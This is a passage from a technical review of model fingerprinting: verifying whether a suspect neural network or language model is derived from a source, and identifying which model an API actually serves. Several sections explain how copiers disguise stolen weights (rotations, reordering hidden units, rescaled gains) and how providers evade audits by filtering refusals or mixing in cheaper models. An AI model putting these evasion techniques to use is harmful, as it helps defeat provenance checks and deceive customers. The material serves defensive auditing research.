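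where S is the source model, C ranges over the copies and M over the independent models. The program can adjust the inputs because the owner has all of these models and can calculate how a small change to an input would affect p. To save time, each of the 1,000 training steps uses only the source model, one copy and one independent model.

To test a suspect model, the owner sends it the 100 finished inputs, passes its outputs to the verifier and flags the suspect if p exceeds a threshold. The inputs only have to produce outputs that let the verifier distinguish copies from other models, so they no longer need to lie near a decision boundary or produce a particular label.

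Pan and colleagues tested MetaV on a skin-cancer classifier, a regression network that predicts doses of the blood thinner warfarin, and a generator of clothing images. For each, they built 70 copies and 70 independent models, then randomly split the 140 equally between training and testing. On the 70 test models for the skin-cancer classifier, MetaV flagged every copy and no independent models. Pan and colleagues chose the threshold by looking at the test models, but this probably made little difference, because many thresholds would have worked. Cao and colleagues had devised a measure for IPGuard that is higher when a wider range of thresholds works. On this measure, MetaV scored 0.86 for the skin-cancer classifier and IPGuard scored 0.27. MetaV scored above 0.98 for warfarin and clothing.

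The random split made the test easier than a real investigation. Of the 70 skin-cancer copies, only 14 were distilled, while 48 were pruned versions of the source model that differed mainly in how much had been removed. The test half therefore contained models very similar to those the verifier had trained on. It also had only about 35 independent models, so even with no false matches, the underlying false positive rate could still be about 8%.

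### LiteGuard

Training dozens of models for comparison takes a lot of computing time. Pan and colleagues estimated that building a set of over 100 for ImageNet would take more than 50 days on mid-range hardware. With fewer models, MetaV tends to overfit, learning peculiarities of the models it has seen and then failing on new ones. LiteGuard, released in March 2026 by the same group as AnaFP, has two remedies.

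One way to enlarge the sets of copies and independent models is to add checkpoints from partway through each network's training. Yang and colleagues trained their CIFAR-100 classifier for 600 passes through the data and saved a checkpoint every 20 passes from the 400th onwards. Checkpoints of the source model are added to the set of copies, and those of an independent model to the independent set. This takes almost no extra computation, since the networks have to be trained anyway. Checkpoints from the middle of training help most, because very early ones give nearly random answers and very late ones hardly differ from the finished model.

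The other remedy is to give each fingerprint input x its own small verifier. The verifier v multiplies each number in a model's output y by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum to a value between 0 and 1:

v(y) = σ(w · y), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

The program trains each pair of input and verifier separately. At every step it draws a model C from the set of copies and a model M from the independent set, and it adjusts x and w to reduce the loss

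L = −0.5 log v(S(x)) − log v(C(x)) − 1.5 log(1 − v(M(x))).

Suppose the verifier returns 0.9 for the source model, 0.8 for the copy and 0.3 for the independent model. The three loss terms are then about 0.05, 0.22 and 0.54, so the independent model contributes most of the loss. Its weight of 1.5 equals the sum of the other two weights, which keeps the verifier from being biased towards either verdict.

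To judge a suspect, the owner averages the results of all N verifiers,

s = (v₁(y₁) + v₂(y₂) + … + v_N(y_N)) / N,

and flags the suspect if s exceeds a threshold. N was 100 in the experiments. CIFAR-100 images have 3,072 colour values and its classifiers have 100 outputs, so each LiteGuard pair involves 3,172 adjustable numbers. MetaV, with a verifier of the size that Pan and colleagues used, would have to fit about 1.3 million at once.

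Yang and colleagues tested both methods on five tasks. Each training set had only one fully trained model: the source for the copies, and one other network for the independent set. The test used 91 copies and 100 independent models, none of which had served for training except the source itself. The AUCs were as follows:

| Task and dataset | Best task-specific method tested | MetaV | LiteGuard | LiteGuard on distilled copies |
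|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification (CIFAR-100) | 0.845 | 0.676 | 0.936 | 0.786 |
| Predicting a protein property (CASP) | None | 0.824 | 0.902 | 0.534 |
| Generating housing data (California Housing) | None | 0.783 | 0.977 | 0.991 |
| Predicting molecular properties (QM9) | 0.608 | 0.598 | 0.803 | 0.645 |
| Generating weather sequences (Weather) | None | 0.854 | 0.971 | 0.991 |

MetaV scored 0.676 on CIFAR-100 and had a perfect result on skin cancer, but it was trained differently in the two experiments. In the original skin cancer experiment, it was trained on about 35 copies and 35 independent models, and the copies included the kinds of modification used in the test. For CIFAR-100, it was trained on only one model of each sort, with no modified copies. It could therefore separate those two networks by any difference between them, including differences that don't help identify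 copies among other models.

MetaV improves when it has more trained models to learn from. On QM9, its AUC rose to 0.849 with 10 models in each set, and with 30 it slightly exceeded the 0.944 that LiteGuard reached with five. LiteGuard's main advantage is therefore that it needs fewer trained models. Its small verifiers account for much of that advantage. When Yang and colleagues put them into MetaV, its AUC rose from 0.676 to 0.793 on CIFAR-100 and from 0.854 to 0.959 on the weather task.

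### A stolen vision model with a new task

MetaV and LiteGuard can handle many tasks, but they assume that the suspect performs the same task as the source model. A thief can change the task. Most vision models have a backbone, which contains most of the weights and extracts features from an image, and a smaller head, which turns those features into an answer. The thief can keep a stolen classifier's backbone, attach a new head and train the resulting model to do segmentation or object detection (drawing a box around each object and naming it). The verifier then receives outputs of the wrong shape.

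*UniReFP* (Geng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tackles this by using only the classes of object a model finds in an image. It keeps the names on a detector's boxes and discards their positions. From a segmentation, it keeps the list of classes that appear anywhere in the picture. Answers in all three formats become lists such as "cat, sofa", which a tester can compare.

To make the fingerprint, the owner needs a classifier that shares the source model's backbone. If the source has another task, the owner attaches a new head and trains only that. The owner then takes 100 training images, divides them into ten groups of ten and lets a program make small changes to the pixels. The program has four aims:

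- For each group it picks five classes at random, and it pushes the classifier towards a probability of 0.9 for each of those classes and 0.1 for every other class on all ten images.
- It makes the backbone's internal activations similar for all the images in a group, because a thief who replaces the head will probably keep these.
- It makes three independently trained classifiers respond differently to the images within a group.
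- It keeps the changes to the pixels small.

A stolen model should therefore find similar objects in all ten images of a group, while an independent one should find different objects. The tester scores the similarity of every pair of answers within a group, from 0 for lists with nothing in common to 1 for identical lists. The lists "cat, dog" and "cat" score about 0.69. The tester then averages the scores within each group and averages the ten group results to get the final score.

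Geng and colleagues tested all six ways of converting a model between classification, detection and segmentation, using three image collections. In each of the 18 cases, they compared 50 repurposed copies with 50 independent models. Every AUC was above 0.8, and 13 were at least 0.97. Classifiers turned into detectors or segmentation models were the easiest to recognise. No existing method was directly comparable, so they took the inputs from an older method for classifiers and applied their own scoring to the answers, which gave AUCs from 0.770 to 0.945. A thief can make a copy harder to recognise by pruning 70% of the backbone's weights before changing the task. This lowered the AUC to 0.753 for segmentation models turned into classifiers.

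The UniReFP score measures only whether a suspect's answers agree with each other, not whether they agree with the source model's, so a bad model that finds a cat in every image would get a perfect score. The results also depend heavily on the starting images. When the program started from random noise instead of photos, the AUC for classifiers turned into detectors fell from 0.993 to 0.126 on one collection, far worse than guessing.

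### What "task-agnostic" does not cover

All of these methods can be used for any task, but each model needs its own fingerprint. An owner with a skin-cancer classifier and a dosing model has to prepare two fingerprints, with separate comparison models for each. MetaV and LiteGuard also need outputs of a fixed size, so Geng and colleagues could not apply either method to object detectors, which return a varying number of boxes. UniReFP can test detectors, but only if the suspect still recognises the same classes as the source. If a thief turns an animal classifier into a vehicle detector, UniReFP cannot compare the two models, and Geng and colleagues know of no other method that would work.

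More general methods can also be less accurate. When the thief did not change the task, LiteGuard had a higher AUC than UniReFP in five of six comparisons on classification and segmentation. On the collection of pet photos, AnaFP, which works only for classifiers, had an AUC of 0.945, compared with 0.920 for LiteGuard and 0.889 for UniReFP. One group of researchers built all three methods and ran these comparisons.

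UniReFP's 0.889 is an average over equal numbers of five kinds of copy. The method recognised four kinds perfectly, with an AUC of 1.000, but scored 0.445 on distilled copies, slightly worse than guessing. LiteGuard scored 0.598 on the same distilled copies and AnaFP 0.727. Results on distillation also vary widely between tasks. LiteGuard detected distilled generators almost perfectly but distilled protein models hardly at all. This may be because the protein model returns a single number, which gives a student little to copy besides the correct answer, while a generator returns many. These methods test for descent fairly well on most tasks, but an owner can't rely on them to detect imitation.

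Every method except TAFA also depends on comparison models. LiteGuard needs at least one independent network for the same task, and UniReFP used three. For common image tasks the owner can download these models, but Yang and colleagues note that public models are scarce in many fields. The experiments involved networks small enough to train a hundred times. The developer of a large language model can't do that, and other developers' models are a poor substitute because they usually divide text into different tokens, so their lists of output probabilities differ in length. Text is also harder to optimise than an image because words can't be adjusted in small steps the way pixel brightness can.

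## Fingerprints read from weights and internal activations

A tester with white-box access can directly compare two models' weights or internal activations to test whether one model is derived from the other. This avoids the need to train comparison models or optimise text inputs. It works for models that developers publish, but not for a model behind an API.

### Why separately trained weights differ

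Training starts with random weights and adjusts them until the model predicts text well. For a model with seven billion weights, a vast number of different settings achieve this, and two runs from different seeds practically never end at the same one.

A simple way to compare two models is to put each model's weights in one long list and compute the cosine similarity of the two lists, which SAC also uses to compare an image classifier's outputs. The similarity is 1 if one list is a positive multiple of the other. For two random lists of n numbers, its size is typically about 1/√n, which is very close to 0 when n is in the billions.

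In *HuRef*, Zeng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) compared Meta's LLaMA-7B in this way with 14 other models of the same size. Ten were derived from LLaMA-7B, including two trained further on 20 gigabytes of Chinese text, and their similarities to it were between 0.996 and 1.000. The other four were independent models with the same design, and their similarities to it were between 0.010 and 0.015.

A thief might try to train a copy until it no longer resembles the source. Zeng and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning LLaMA-7B with a penalty for similarity to its original weights. When the similarity had fallen to 0.97, the model averaged 40.3 on eight benchmarks, compared with 62.5 after the same fine-tuning without the penalty. At 0.87 it averaged 33.4, about what guessing would give. Training a copy to differ from its source therefore seems to ruin it, at least in a short run of fine-tuning,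 but a thief can change the weights in easier ways.

### Changing the weights without changing the output

A language model represents each token by a list of numbers called an embedding, and each layer updates this list. The attention part of a layer brings in information from earlier tokens. It multiplies the list x of the current token by a matrix W_Q to get a "query", and the list x′ of an earlier token by a matrix W_K to get a "key". The score

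x W_Q W_Kᵀ x′ᵀ

determines how much the earlier token influences the current one. (The ᵀ means that rows and columns trade places.) The score depends only on the product W_Q W_Kᵀ, so anyone can change the two matrices as long as their product stays the same.

Here is an example with two-by-two matrices, where a semicolon separates the rows:

W_Q = [1 2; 0 1], W_K = [2 0; 1 1], W_Q W_Kᵀ = [2 3; 0 1].

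Now multiply both by R = [0 1; −1 0], which is a rotation by a quarter turn:

W_Q R = [−2 1; −1 0], W_K R = [0 2; −1 1], (W_Q R)(W_K R)ᵀ = [2 3; 0 1].

The product is the same because R Rᵀ is the identity matrix, so the two rotations cancel. But W_Q and W_Q R have a cosine similarity of 0, as do W_K and W_K R. By this measure the disguised matrices are unrelated to the originals, although the model behaves exactly as before.

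A thief can also reorder parts of the model without changing its output. The second part of each layer, the feed-forward part, computes a set of hidden units from the token's list of numbers and adds up their contributions. Swapping two hidden units, along with all the weights leading into and out of them, doesn't change the sum. A thief can also reorder the positions in the embeddings, as long as every later matrix follows the same new order. A short program can apply all of these changes to a stolen model without any training.

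### HuRef

HuRef multiplies matrices together so that such changes cancel. For each layer it computes three tables, which Zeng and colleagues call invariant terms:

M_a = X W_Q W_Kᵀ Xᵀ

M_b = X W_V W_O Xᵀ

M_f = X W₁ W₂ Xᵀ

X holds the embeddings of selected tokens, one per row. W_V and W_O are the attention matrices that determine what information passes from one token to another, and W₁ and W₂ are the matrices before and after the hidden units. If a thief reorders the embedding positions with a matrix P, X becomes XP, W_Q becomes PᵀW_Q and W_K becomes PᵀW_K. In M_a, each P is then next to a Pᵀ, and the pairs cancel. If the thief also rotates W_Q and W_K, that rotation cancels as in the example above.

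The choice of tokens matters because a copier may have added new ones, for instance to support another language. Zeng and colleagues split a large standard collection of text into the model's tokens and keep the 4,096 rarest that occur in it, because later training changes the embeddings of rare tokens least. Each table then has 4,096 rows and columns, whatever the model's size.

The ten models derived from LLaMA-7B had similarities of 0.91 to 1.00 on these tables, and the four independent models had at most 0.03. HuRef, short for "human-readable fingerprint", then uses an image generator to turn the tables into a picture of a dog. Models with a common base get similar pictures. A developer can publish the picture without revealing any weights, though the public has to trust that it came from the right model.

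Zhu and colleagues found a change that preserves both a model's design and its output but that Zeng and colleagues had missed, though they believed they had covered every such change. Before each part of a layer, a normalisation step rescales the token's list to a standard size and multiplies each position by a stored number, the gain. HuRef's equations leave this step out. Zhu and colleagues rotated the embeddings, replaced the gains with other numbers and adjusted the later matrices to compensate, and proved that the output stays the same. But M_a for Llama 2-7B and its disguised copy had a similarity of only 0.08, lower than the 0.13 for Llama 2-7B and AmberChat, an independent model. They also tried to reverse the disguise by calculating the rotation that best aligned two models, but this didn't help because they could align independent models too.

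### REEF and centred kernel alignment

Another approach is to compare what the two networks compute. *REEF* (2024) feeds the same inputs to both models and records the activations in a chosen layer. Each model yields a matrix with one row per input and one column per activation, X for the source and Y for the suspect. After subtracting each column's average, the tester calculates the centred kernel alignment, or CKA:

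CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The same number comes from a more intuitive calculation. XXᵀ is a table of how similar the source's activations are for every pair of inputs, YYᵀ is the same table for the suspect, and CKA is the cosine similarity of the two tables. SAC compared image classifiers in much the same way, but used their outputs.

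For example, suppose the source has two activations, and three inputs give the rows (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1). A copier rotates the rows by a quarter turn and doubles them, giving (0, 2), (−2, 0) and (2, −2). Every row has changed, but each entry in the copy's table of dot products between rows is four times the matching entry in the source's, so the CKA is 1.

*AttnDiff* (2026), which proposes a fingerprint based on attention, includes a proof that reordering a model's activations, rotating them or multiplying them all by one positive number does not change CKA. Reordering the inputs has no effect either, as long as both models get the same order. CKA does change if some activations are stretched more than others. The two models can have different numbers of activations, so CKA can compare a model with a copy that has narrower layers.

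Unrelated models can also get high scores, partly because CKA is biased upward when there are few inputs. In the example above, an unrelated model with a single activation of 1, −2 and 1 on the three inputs would have a CKA of 0.47. More inputs reduce this bias, and *Beyond QA Matching* (2026) used 200 statements when it reproduced REEF.

The number of inputs is only part of the problem. In *AWM*, Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2025), several of whom had also worked on HuRef, ran REEF on 90 pairs of independent models. The average similarity was 0.42 for pairs of 7-billion-weight models and 0.47 for pairs of 13-billion-weight models. LLaMA 2-13B and OpenLLaMA-13B, which share no weights, scored 0.96. Similar training data may explain that score, since the developers of OpenLLaMA set out to reproduce the original LLaMA. That explanation is less obvious for Mistral and MPT, which come from different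 companies and scored 0.83.

Evaluations of REEF also disagree. Zeng and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.778, while *Beyond QA Matching* obtained 0.95 to 0.97 on other models. A high CKA is therefore hard to interpret without scores for many similar but independent models.

A single layer's activations show only one stage of a model's computation. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (October 2026) proposes using the course of the computation, or computational trajectory, as the fingerprint instead. If trajectories distinguish models better than single-layer activations do, they could reduce false matches between networks that reach similar representations through different computations.

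### AWM

AWM applies CKA to weights, using only the embeddings and the matrices W_Q and W_K. A thief can rotate the columns of W_Q and W_K, as in the two-by-two example, but CKA ignores such rotations. The rows correspond to embedding positions, and CKA requires them to be in the same order in both models, so the tester has to undo any reordering first.

To do this, the tester takes the tokens that both models have and computes the cosine similarity between every embedding position in the source and every one in the suspect. The tester then pairs the positions one to one so that the total similarity, ignoring minus signs, is as high as possible. Suppose position 1 of the source has similarities of 0.90 and 0.80 to the suspect's positions 1 and 2, while position 2 of the source has 0.85 and 0.10. Taking the best single match first would pair 1 with 1 and leave 2 with 2, for a total of 1.00.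 Pairing them the other way gives 0.80 + 0.85 = 1.65. This is an assignment problem, and the Hungarian algorithm, a standard method, finds the best pairing even for thousands of positions. If a matched pair has a negative similarity, the thief has probably flipped the sign, and the tester flips it back.

The tester then puts the source's rows in the suspect's order and, for each layer, computes the CKA between the two models' W_Q matrices and between their W_K matrices. Zeng and colleagues use a version of CKA that corrects for small-sample bias and can range from −1 to 1. The final score is the average absolute value of these CKA values over all layers. If the models have different numbers of layers, the tester solves a second assignment problem to decide which layers to compare.

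For Llama 2-7B, eight derived models scored between 0.968 and 1.000, and eight independent models scored at most 0.008. The highest score among the 90 unrelated pairs was 0.015, so the gap between derived and unrelated models was far wider than REEF's. A comparison takes under 30 seconds on one consumer graphics card.

Zeng and colleagues argue that the normalisation step rules out most changes to the embeddings other than reordering, sign flips and multiplication by a constant. The disguise that Zhu and colleagues used against HuRef seems to be an exception. It rotates the embeddings so that each new position is a mixture of many old ones, which no one-to-one pairing can reverse. AWM would probably fail to recognise a model disguised this way.

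### The spread of the weights and random rotations

Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*, reduce each matrix to one number, the standard deviation σ of its weights. The W_Q matrices of a model with L layers give a sequence σ₁, σ₂, …, σ_L. They subtract the sequence's mean, divide by its standard deviation and compute the correlation with the suspect's sequence. They repeat this for W_K, W_V and W_O. If one model has fewer layers, they interpolate its sequence to match the other's length.

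Reordering the weights in a matrix does not affect their spread, and a rotation hardly changes it. The pattern also remains after ordinary training. Yoon and colleagues found almost identical curves for Llama 3.1-70B and a version that NVIDIA had fine-tuned. They also found very similar curves for Qwen-1.8B and Qwen1.5-MoE. Qwen's developers had made Qwen1.5-MoE from Qwen-1.8B by upcycling, which turns an ordinary network into one that uses only some of its parts for each token. Yoon and colleagues then used the method to accuse Huawei of building its Pangu Pro MoE model from Qwen2.5-14B, which led to a public dispute.

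However, the fingerprint contains very little information. A model with 48 layers yields only 192 numbers, and many models may show similar broad trends from the first layer to the last. Most pairs of models that Yoon and colleagues compared had correlations between 0.3 and 0.7, so even a fairly high value is not unusual. A thief can also change the fingerprint without affecting the output. Doubling W_Q and halving W_K in the same layer changes the pattern of spreads but leaves the product of the two matrices the same. Scaling the whole sequence to a standard size can't correct this, because the thief can choose a different factor for each layer.

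*Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (2026) also builds a model-level summary from the weights but compares the summaries using CKA. According to the paper, CKA ignores the sign of the correlation when each summary is a single column of numbers, so two models with exactly opposite patterns get the same score as two identical ones.

*Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology* (2025) presents a method called MDIR, which uses far more of the information in a matrix. It relies on polar decomposition, a way of splitting a square matrix M into

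M = UP,

where U is a rotation, possibly with a reflection, and P only stretches. If X and Y are corresponding weight matrices from two models, decomposing XᵀY gives the rotation U that brings X as close as possible to Y. Zhu and colleagues had found that such a rotation exists even for independent models, so its existence proves nothing. MDIR therefore compares the rotation with a random one. It calculates how improbable the result would be by chance, using large deviation theory, the mathematics of very rare events.

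In 4,096 dimensions, the diagonal entries of a random rotation typically sum to within one or two of zero, whereas for an undisguised copy, U is close to the identity matrix, whose diagonal sums to 4,096.

### A test with an exact p-value

A similarity score alone doesn't show how often independent models would match equally well. Researchers usually estimate this by measuring many independent models, but Zhu and colleagues generate the comparison from the source model itself, using the fact that the order of its hidden units is arbitrary.

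The tester chooses any measure of how well two models match, such as the distance between their weights. The next step is to make T copies of the source with their hidden units in random order and measure how well each copy matches the suspect. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of reordered copies that match at least as well as the original) / (T + 1).

Suppose T is 99. If the suspect derives from the source, its units are still in the source's order, so the original should match better than all 99 reordered copies, and p is 0.01. If the suspect is independent, the original order has no advantage over the others. If, for example, 60 reordered copies match at least as well as the original, p is 0.61.

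This p-value is exact under two assumptions about the source. The random starting weights must not favour any order of the units, and training must treat all units alike. In symbols, if π is a reordering, θ⁰ the starting weights and A the training procedure, then

A(π(θ⁰)) = π(A(θ⁰)).

The second condition means that reordering the units before training leads to the same model as reordering them afterwards. The usual training algorithms meet it, but a procedure that set each unit's learning rate by its position would not. When the conditions hold, every reordered copy was as likely to come out of training as the original. The original's place in the ranking is therefore random if the suspect is independent, and when T is 99, a p-value of 0.01 or less occurs exactly 1% of the time.

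A developer who knows how their own model was made can rely on the false positive rate without assuming anything about the suspect model or trusting its owner. But a thief can still avoid detection by shuffling the hidden units after copying the model.

With 99 copies the p-value can't be lower than 0.01, so Zhu and colleagues also developed a faster version of the test. It pairs the hidden units of the two models by solving an assignment problem and checks whether paired units have similar positions in both networks. This gives a p-value for each layer, and a standard formula combines them into one.

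The evaluation covered 21 public models with the Llama-7B architecture, which form 210 pairs. In 69 pairs the models had a common origin, and the faster test gave p-values below 10⁻³⁰⁷ for all of them. One of these models was Llemma, a mathematics model made by training Llama 2 on another 750 billion tokens, more than a third as many as Llama 2 was originally trained on. The p-values for independent pairs were spread widely between 0 and 1, as they should be. Comparing outputs was much less reliable. CodeLlama, which derives from Llama 2, differed more from it in next-token probabilities than two independent models did.

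Zhu and colleagues ran an especially demanding check on two models they had trained on the same data from different seeds. They applied four tests at four stages of training, and the lowest of the 16 p-values was 0.027. That is about the minimum chance would produce among 16 values, so even near-identical training didn't cause a false match.

Zhu and colleagues built another test for suspect models whose hidden units a thief may have shuffled. In many language models, each hidden unit multiplies two numbers, one from each of two matrices called the gate and up projections. The test matches each unit in one model with a unit in the other, first by their gate values and then separately by their up values. A thief who shuffles one matrix must shuffle the other in the same way or the model will break, so the two matchings should agree if the suspect is a copy and be unrelated if the models are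 independent.

This test detected the disguised copies that HuRef had missed, and it still worked after Zhu and colleagues retrained individual feed-forward parts from scratch. Although it is harder to evade, it lacks the guarantee. Its results behaved like p-values across 141 independent pairs, but there is no proof that they always will.

### Traces of the random starting weights

All these methods depend on something from the start of training lasting to the end. *Transformers Are Born Biased* found this in small language models. In November 2026, Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* reported it in some of the largest public models. The lab was trying to find out which chips the developers had used.

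A trained weight is its random starting value plus all the changes made during training. The starting values may account for only a small part of the trained weights, but there are so many weights that even a tiny correlation between the two is detectable. With N unrelated pairs of numbers, chance correlations are typically about 1/√N in size. For 100 million weights that is 0.0001, so a correlation of 0.01 with the right starting values would be 100 times the typical chance value, or 100 sigma.

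A graphics chip uses many parallel threads to generate the starting values from the seed, and the number of threads affects which value goes where. Unemployment Labs searched roughly 6 trillion combinations of seed and layout for those that best reproduced the traces in each model. Owen (2026) explains in *What the Blackwell fingerprint in Chinese AI models means* that the conclusion about the chips depends on a single inferred number, the thread count.

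Six models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Ant Group matched NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, which need a US licence for export to China. The strongest match for each model was between 49 and 1,385 sigma, whereas the strongest chance match among so many combinations should reach about 8 sigma. The method also gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had publicly named their hardware. For two of the six models, Unemployment Labs reproduced the match on real Blackwell chips. The only other explanation it identified was specially configured AMD hardware, which it ruled out for one model and considered very unlikely for the other five.

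This is strong evidence about which chips generated the starting weights. It doesn't prove that the same chips were used for training, or show where they were or how the companies got access to them. It also isn't evidence of copying, because a trace of NVIDIA's hardware doesn't show whose model the weights came from.

A recovered seed could help show whether one model was derived from another. Unemployment Labs found that Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1-Pro started from the same seed, and suggested that K3.1-Pro may be K3 with additional training. A seed shared by models from two different companies might not be a sign of copying, because developers who use the same software, hardware, model design and default seed could start from identical weights without seeing each other's models. Zhu and colleagues' test assumes independent starting weights, so it could link two such models even if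 neither was copied.

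## Finding out which language model answers behind an API

A customer with only API access has to check a language model's identity from the text it returns. Providers have a financial reason to cheat, because a smaller or quantised model costs less to run than the one they advertise. Requests may also pass through several companies, any of which could swap the model.

### Why the same model gives different answers

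Because sampling is random, two different answers to one question don't prove that they came from different models. Setting the temperature to zero makes the program always pick the most probable token, but answers from the same model can still differ. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B at temperature zero on 100 questions, and no provider's answers exactly matched those from the copies the researchers ran themselves. They attribute this to differences in the providers' software and small variations in how graphics chips calculate. A tiny rounding difference can change which of two almost equally probable tokens is picked, and the texts diverge from then on.

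The application around the model also affects its answers. Most applications add a system prompt, hidden instructions that come before the user's message. Some also search a collection of documents and insert the results into the prompt, which is called retrieval-augmented generation.

Asking the model for its name doesn't work either. *LLMmap* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) found that many models gave another model's name, often because their developers had trained them on text from OpenAI's models. *Contagious Fingerprints* (Tian, 2026) reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash called itself ChatGPT in 64% of new conversations. A provider can also write a false name into the system prompt.

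### LLMmap

LLMmap identifies a model from its answers to eight questions. A good question gets answers that differ between models but change little with the system prompt. Pasquini and colleagues collected about 50 candidates and used a search program to pick eight that worked well together. The candidates included harmful requests, which models refuse in characteristic words, and sentences that mix several languages. "Who created you?" was also useful, because even a false answer can identify a model that gives it consistently. For example, Phi-3-mini answered that it was GPT-4, while the larger Phi-3-medium correctly answered that it was Phi.

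An existing language model converts each of the eight questions and its answer into a list of numbers. A small neural network with about eight million weights combines the eight lists and identifies the most likely model. To train the network, Pasquini and colleagues ran each of 42 model versions in 75 simulated applications with different temperatures, system prompts and ways of inserting documents. They tested it on applications with settings not used in training.

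The network identified the right version 95.3% of the time, and about 90% of the time with only three questions. It did worst on Llama-3-70B-Instruct, at about 85%, mainly because it confused that model with fine-tuned versions of it. Another variant of LLMmap compares the answers with a database of known models, so users can add a new model without retraining the network. It was right 81.2% of the time on models left out of its training.

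A provider who knows the questions can interfere with the identification. When the simulated applications replaced every answer that contained a refusal or the name of a model or company, LLMmap's accuracy fell by more than half. Pasquini and colleagues recovered roughly the original accuracy by switching to other kinds of question.

In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) later used LLMmap to test "shadow APIs", which resell access to models such as GPT-5 in countries where the developers don't offer it. They found 17 of these services in the code of 187 research papers. They tested 24 endpoints, each one a model offered by one of three services, and 11 failed the LLMmap check. One endpoint sold as GPT-5 matched GLM-4-9B, a far smaller model, according to *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, a review of such audits by Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026). Zhang, Jiang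 and colleagues caution that a match is evidence of which model is answering, not proof, and that it doesn't establish what the operator intended. They also found that Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.8% of a set of medical questions correctly through Google's own API, but only about 37% through the shadow APIs.

LLMmap is also unreliable in long conversations. Tian set a threshold using new conversations, then asked genuine models LLMmap's questions partway through longer ones. The test wrongly flagged them 35% to 100% of the time, depending on the model, partly because their answers began to refer to the earlier conversation.

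The victim of an automated cyberattack can't query the attacker's model. *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) gets around this with decoy services that make an attacking agent write something before it can continue. One decoy requires a written change record before it releases passwords. The wording of such texts, together with any model name the agent gives, identified the right model out of 15 about 90% of the time. Other traps revealed which of four harnesses (the software that runs the model and its tools) the attacker was using, with 92% accuracy. Agents told to give a false model name still wrote in a recognisable way.

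### Testing whether two sets of answers differ

A customer often only needs to know whether an API is serving the model they paid for. Gao and colleagues test this by comparing the API's answers with those of a trusted copy of that model.

Their measure of the difference is the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD. They first define the similarity k(y, y′) of two answers to the same prompt as the number of positions at which they have the same character. The MMD is then

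MMD = (average k between two trusted answers) + (average k between two API answers) − 2 × (average k between a trusted answer and an API answer).

Suppose the trusted copy answers "cat" and "car", and the API answers "cot" and "dot". The two trusted answers have the same letter in two positions, and so do the two API answers. The four mixed pairs match in 2, 1, 1 and 0 positions, an average of 1. The MMD is 2 + 2 − 2 × 1 = 2. If the models were the same, mixed pairs would be as similar on average as pairs from the same source, and the MMD would be close to zero.

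The tester can check whether an MMD is too large to be due to chance by shuffling the answers between the two sets many times and recalculating the MMD each time. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give an MMD at least as large as the original.

With 25 prompts and ten answers per prompt from each of the two models being compared, the test had a median power (the probability of detecting a real difference) of 77.4% against quantised and watermarked models. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models in summer 2024, for under a dollar per audit. Eleven differed from the weights Meta had published. Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B was about as far from the original as GPT-3.5 Turbo. Its answers were less varied than the original's, which a different sampling setting might also explain, so the result doesn't prove that Perplexity had substituted another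 model.

Comparing characters position by position can cause false alarms. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) found that the MMD test flagged Hugging Face's version of Mistral-7B every time. The service left out the space at the start of each answer, which shifted every later character by one position. After they restored the space, the test flagged the model 21% of the time.

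Their own test scores whole answers instead. The tester sends each of 100 ordinary prompts to the API once and to a local copy of the model 100 times. For every token in an answer, the local copy shows where that token stood in its list of likely next tokens. The score s is the average logarithm of these positions. For prompt i, the tester then calculates the rank of the API's answer among the m local ones:

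rᵢ = (number of local answers with a lower score + U × number of ties) / m,

where U is a random number between 0 and 1. If the API runs the same model, its answer is equally likely to land anywhere among the local answers, so the ranks should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. A standard formula, the Cramér–von Mises statistic, measures how far n ranks are from an even spread:

ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ ((2i − 1)/(2n) − r₍ᵢ₎)²,

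where r₍ᵢ₎ is the i-th smallest rank. With four prompts, an ideal spread would be 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875. Ranks of 0.1, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9 are close to that and give an ω² of 0.02. Ranks of 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95 give 0.61, because the API's answers consistently contain less likely tokens than the local copy's.

Zhu, Ye and colleagues compared the rank test and the MMD test when a provider sends only some requests to a quantised model. They averaged each test's statistical power over all shares of requests from 0% to 100%. For three models stored in 4 bits per weight, the rank test averaged 39% to 64% and the MMD test 21% to 63%. For 8-bit versions of Gemma and Mistral, neither test averaged more than 9%. The rank test needs a local copy of the model, so customers can't use it to check a proprietary model such as Claude.

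Mixing answers from two models is an effective way to avoid detection. When Cai and colleagues took one answer in five from an 8-bit version of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the MMD test detected the substitution about 5% of the time, no more often than it would wrongly flag an honest provider.

### Random numbers and single words

Language models are bad at choosing at random, and different models favour different answers. When Bruckner (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, repeatedly asked models for a random number between 1 and 100, Qwen3-Max answered 42 every time, Claude Sonnet 5 favoured 47 and Llama 3.3 favoured 53. These preferences make an inexpensive fingerprint because an answer can be as short as one token.

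Bruckner used ten such tasks, including naming a colour, an animal or a city, and asked each in English, Russian, Chinese and Arabic, which made 40 prompts. He sent every prompt 30 times to each of 165 models, or 15 times if the model was expensive. The 326,047 answers cost $34.44 in total.

To compare two models on one prompt, he calculates the Jensen–Shannon divergence between their answer distributions p and q:

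JSD(p, q) = ½ Σ p log₂(p/a) + ½ Σ q log₂(q/a), where a = (p + q)/2.

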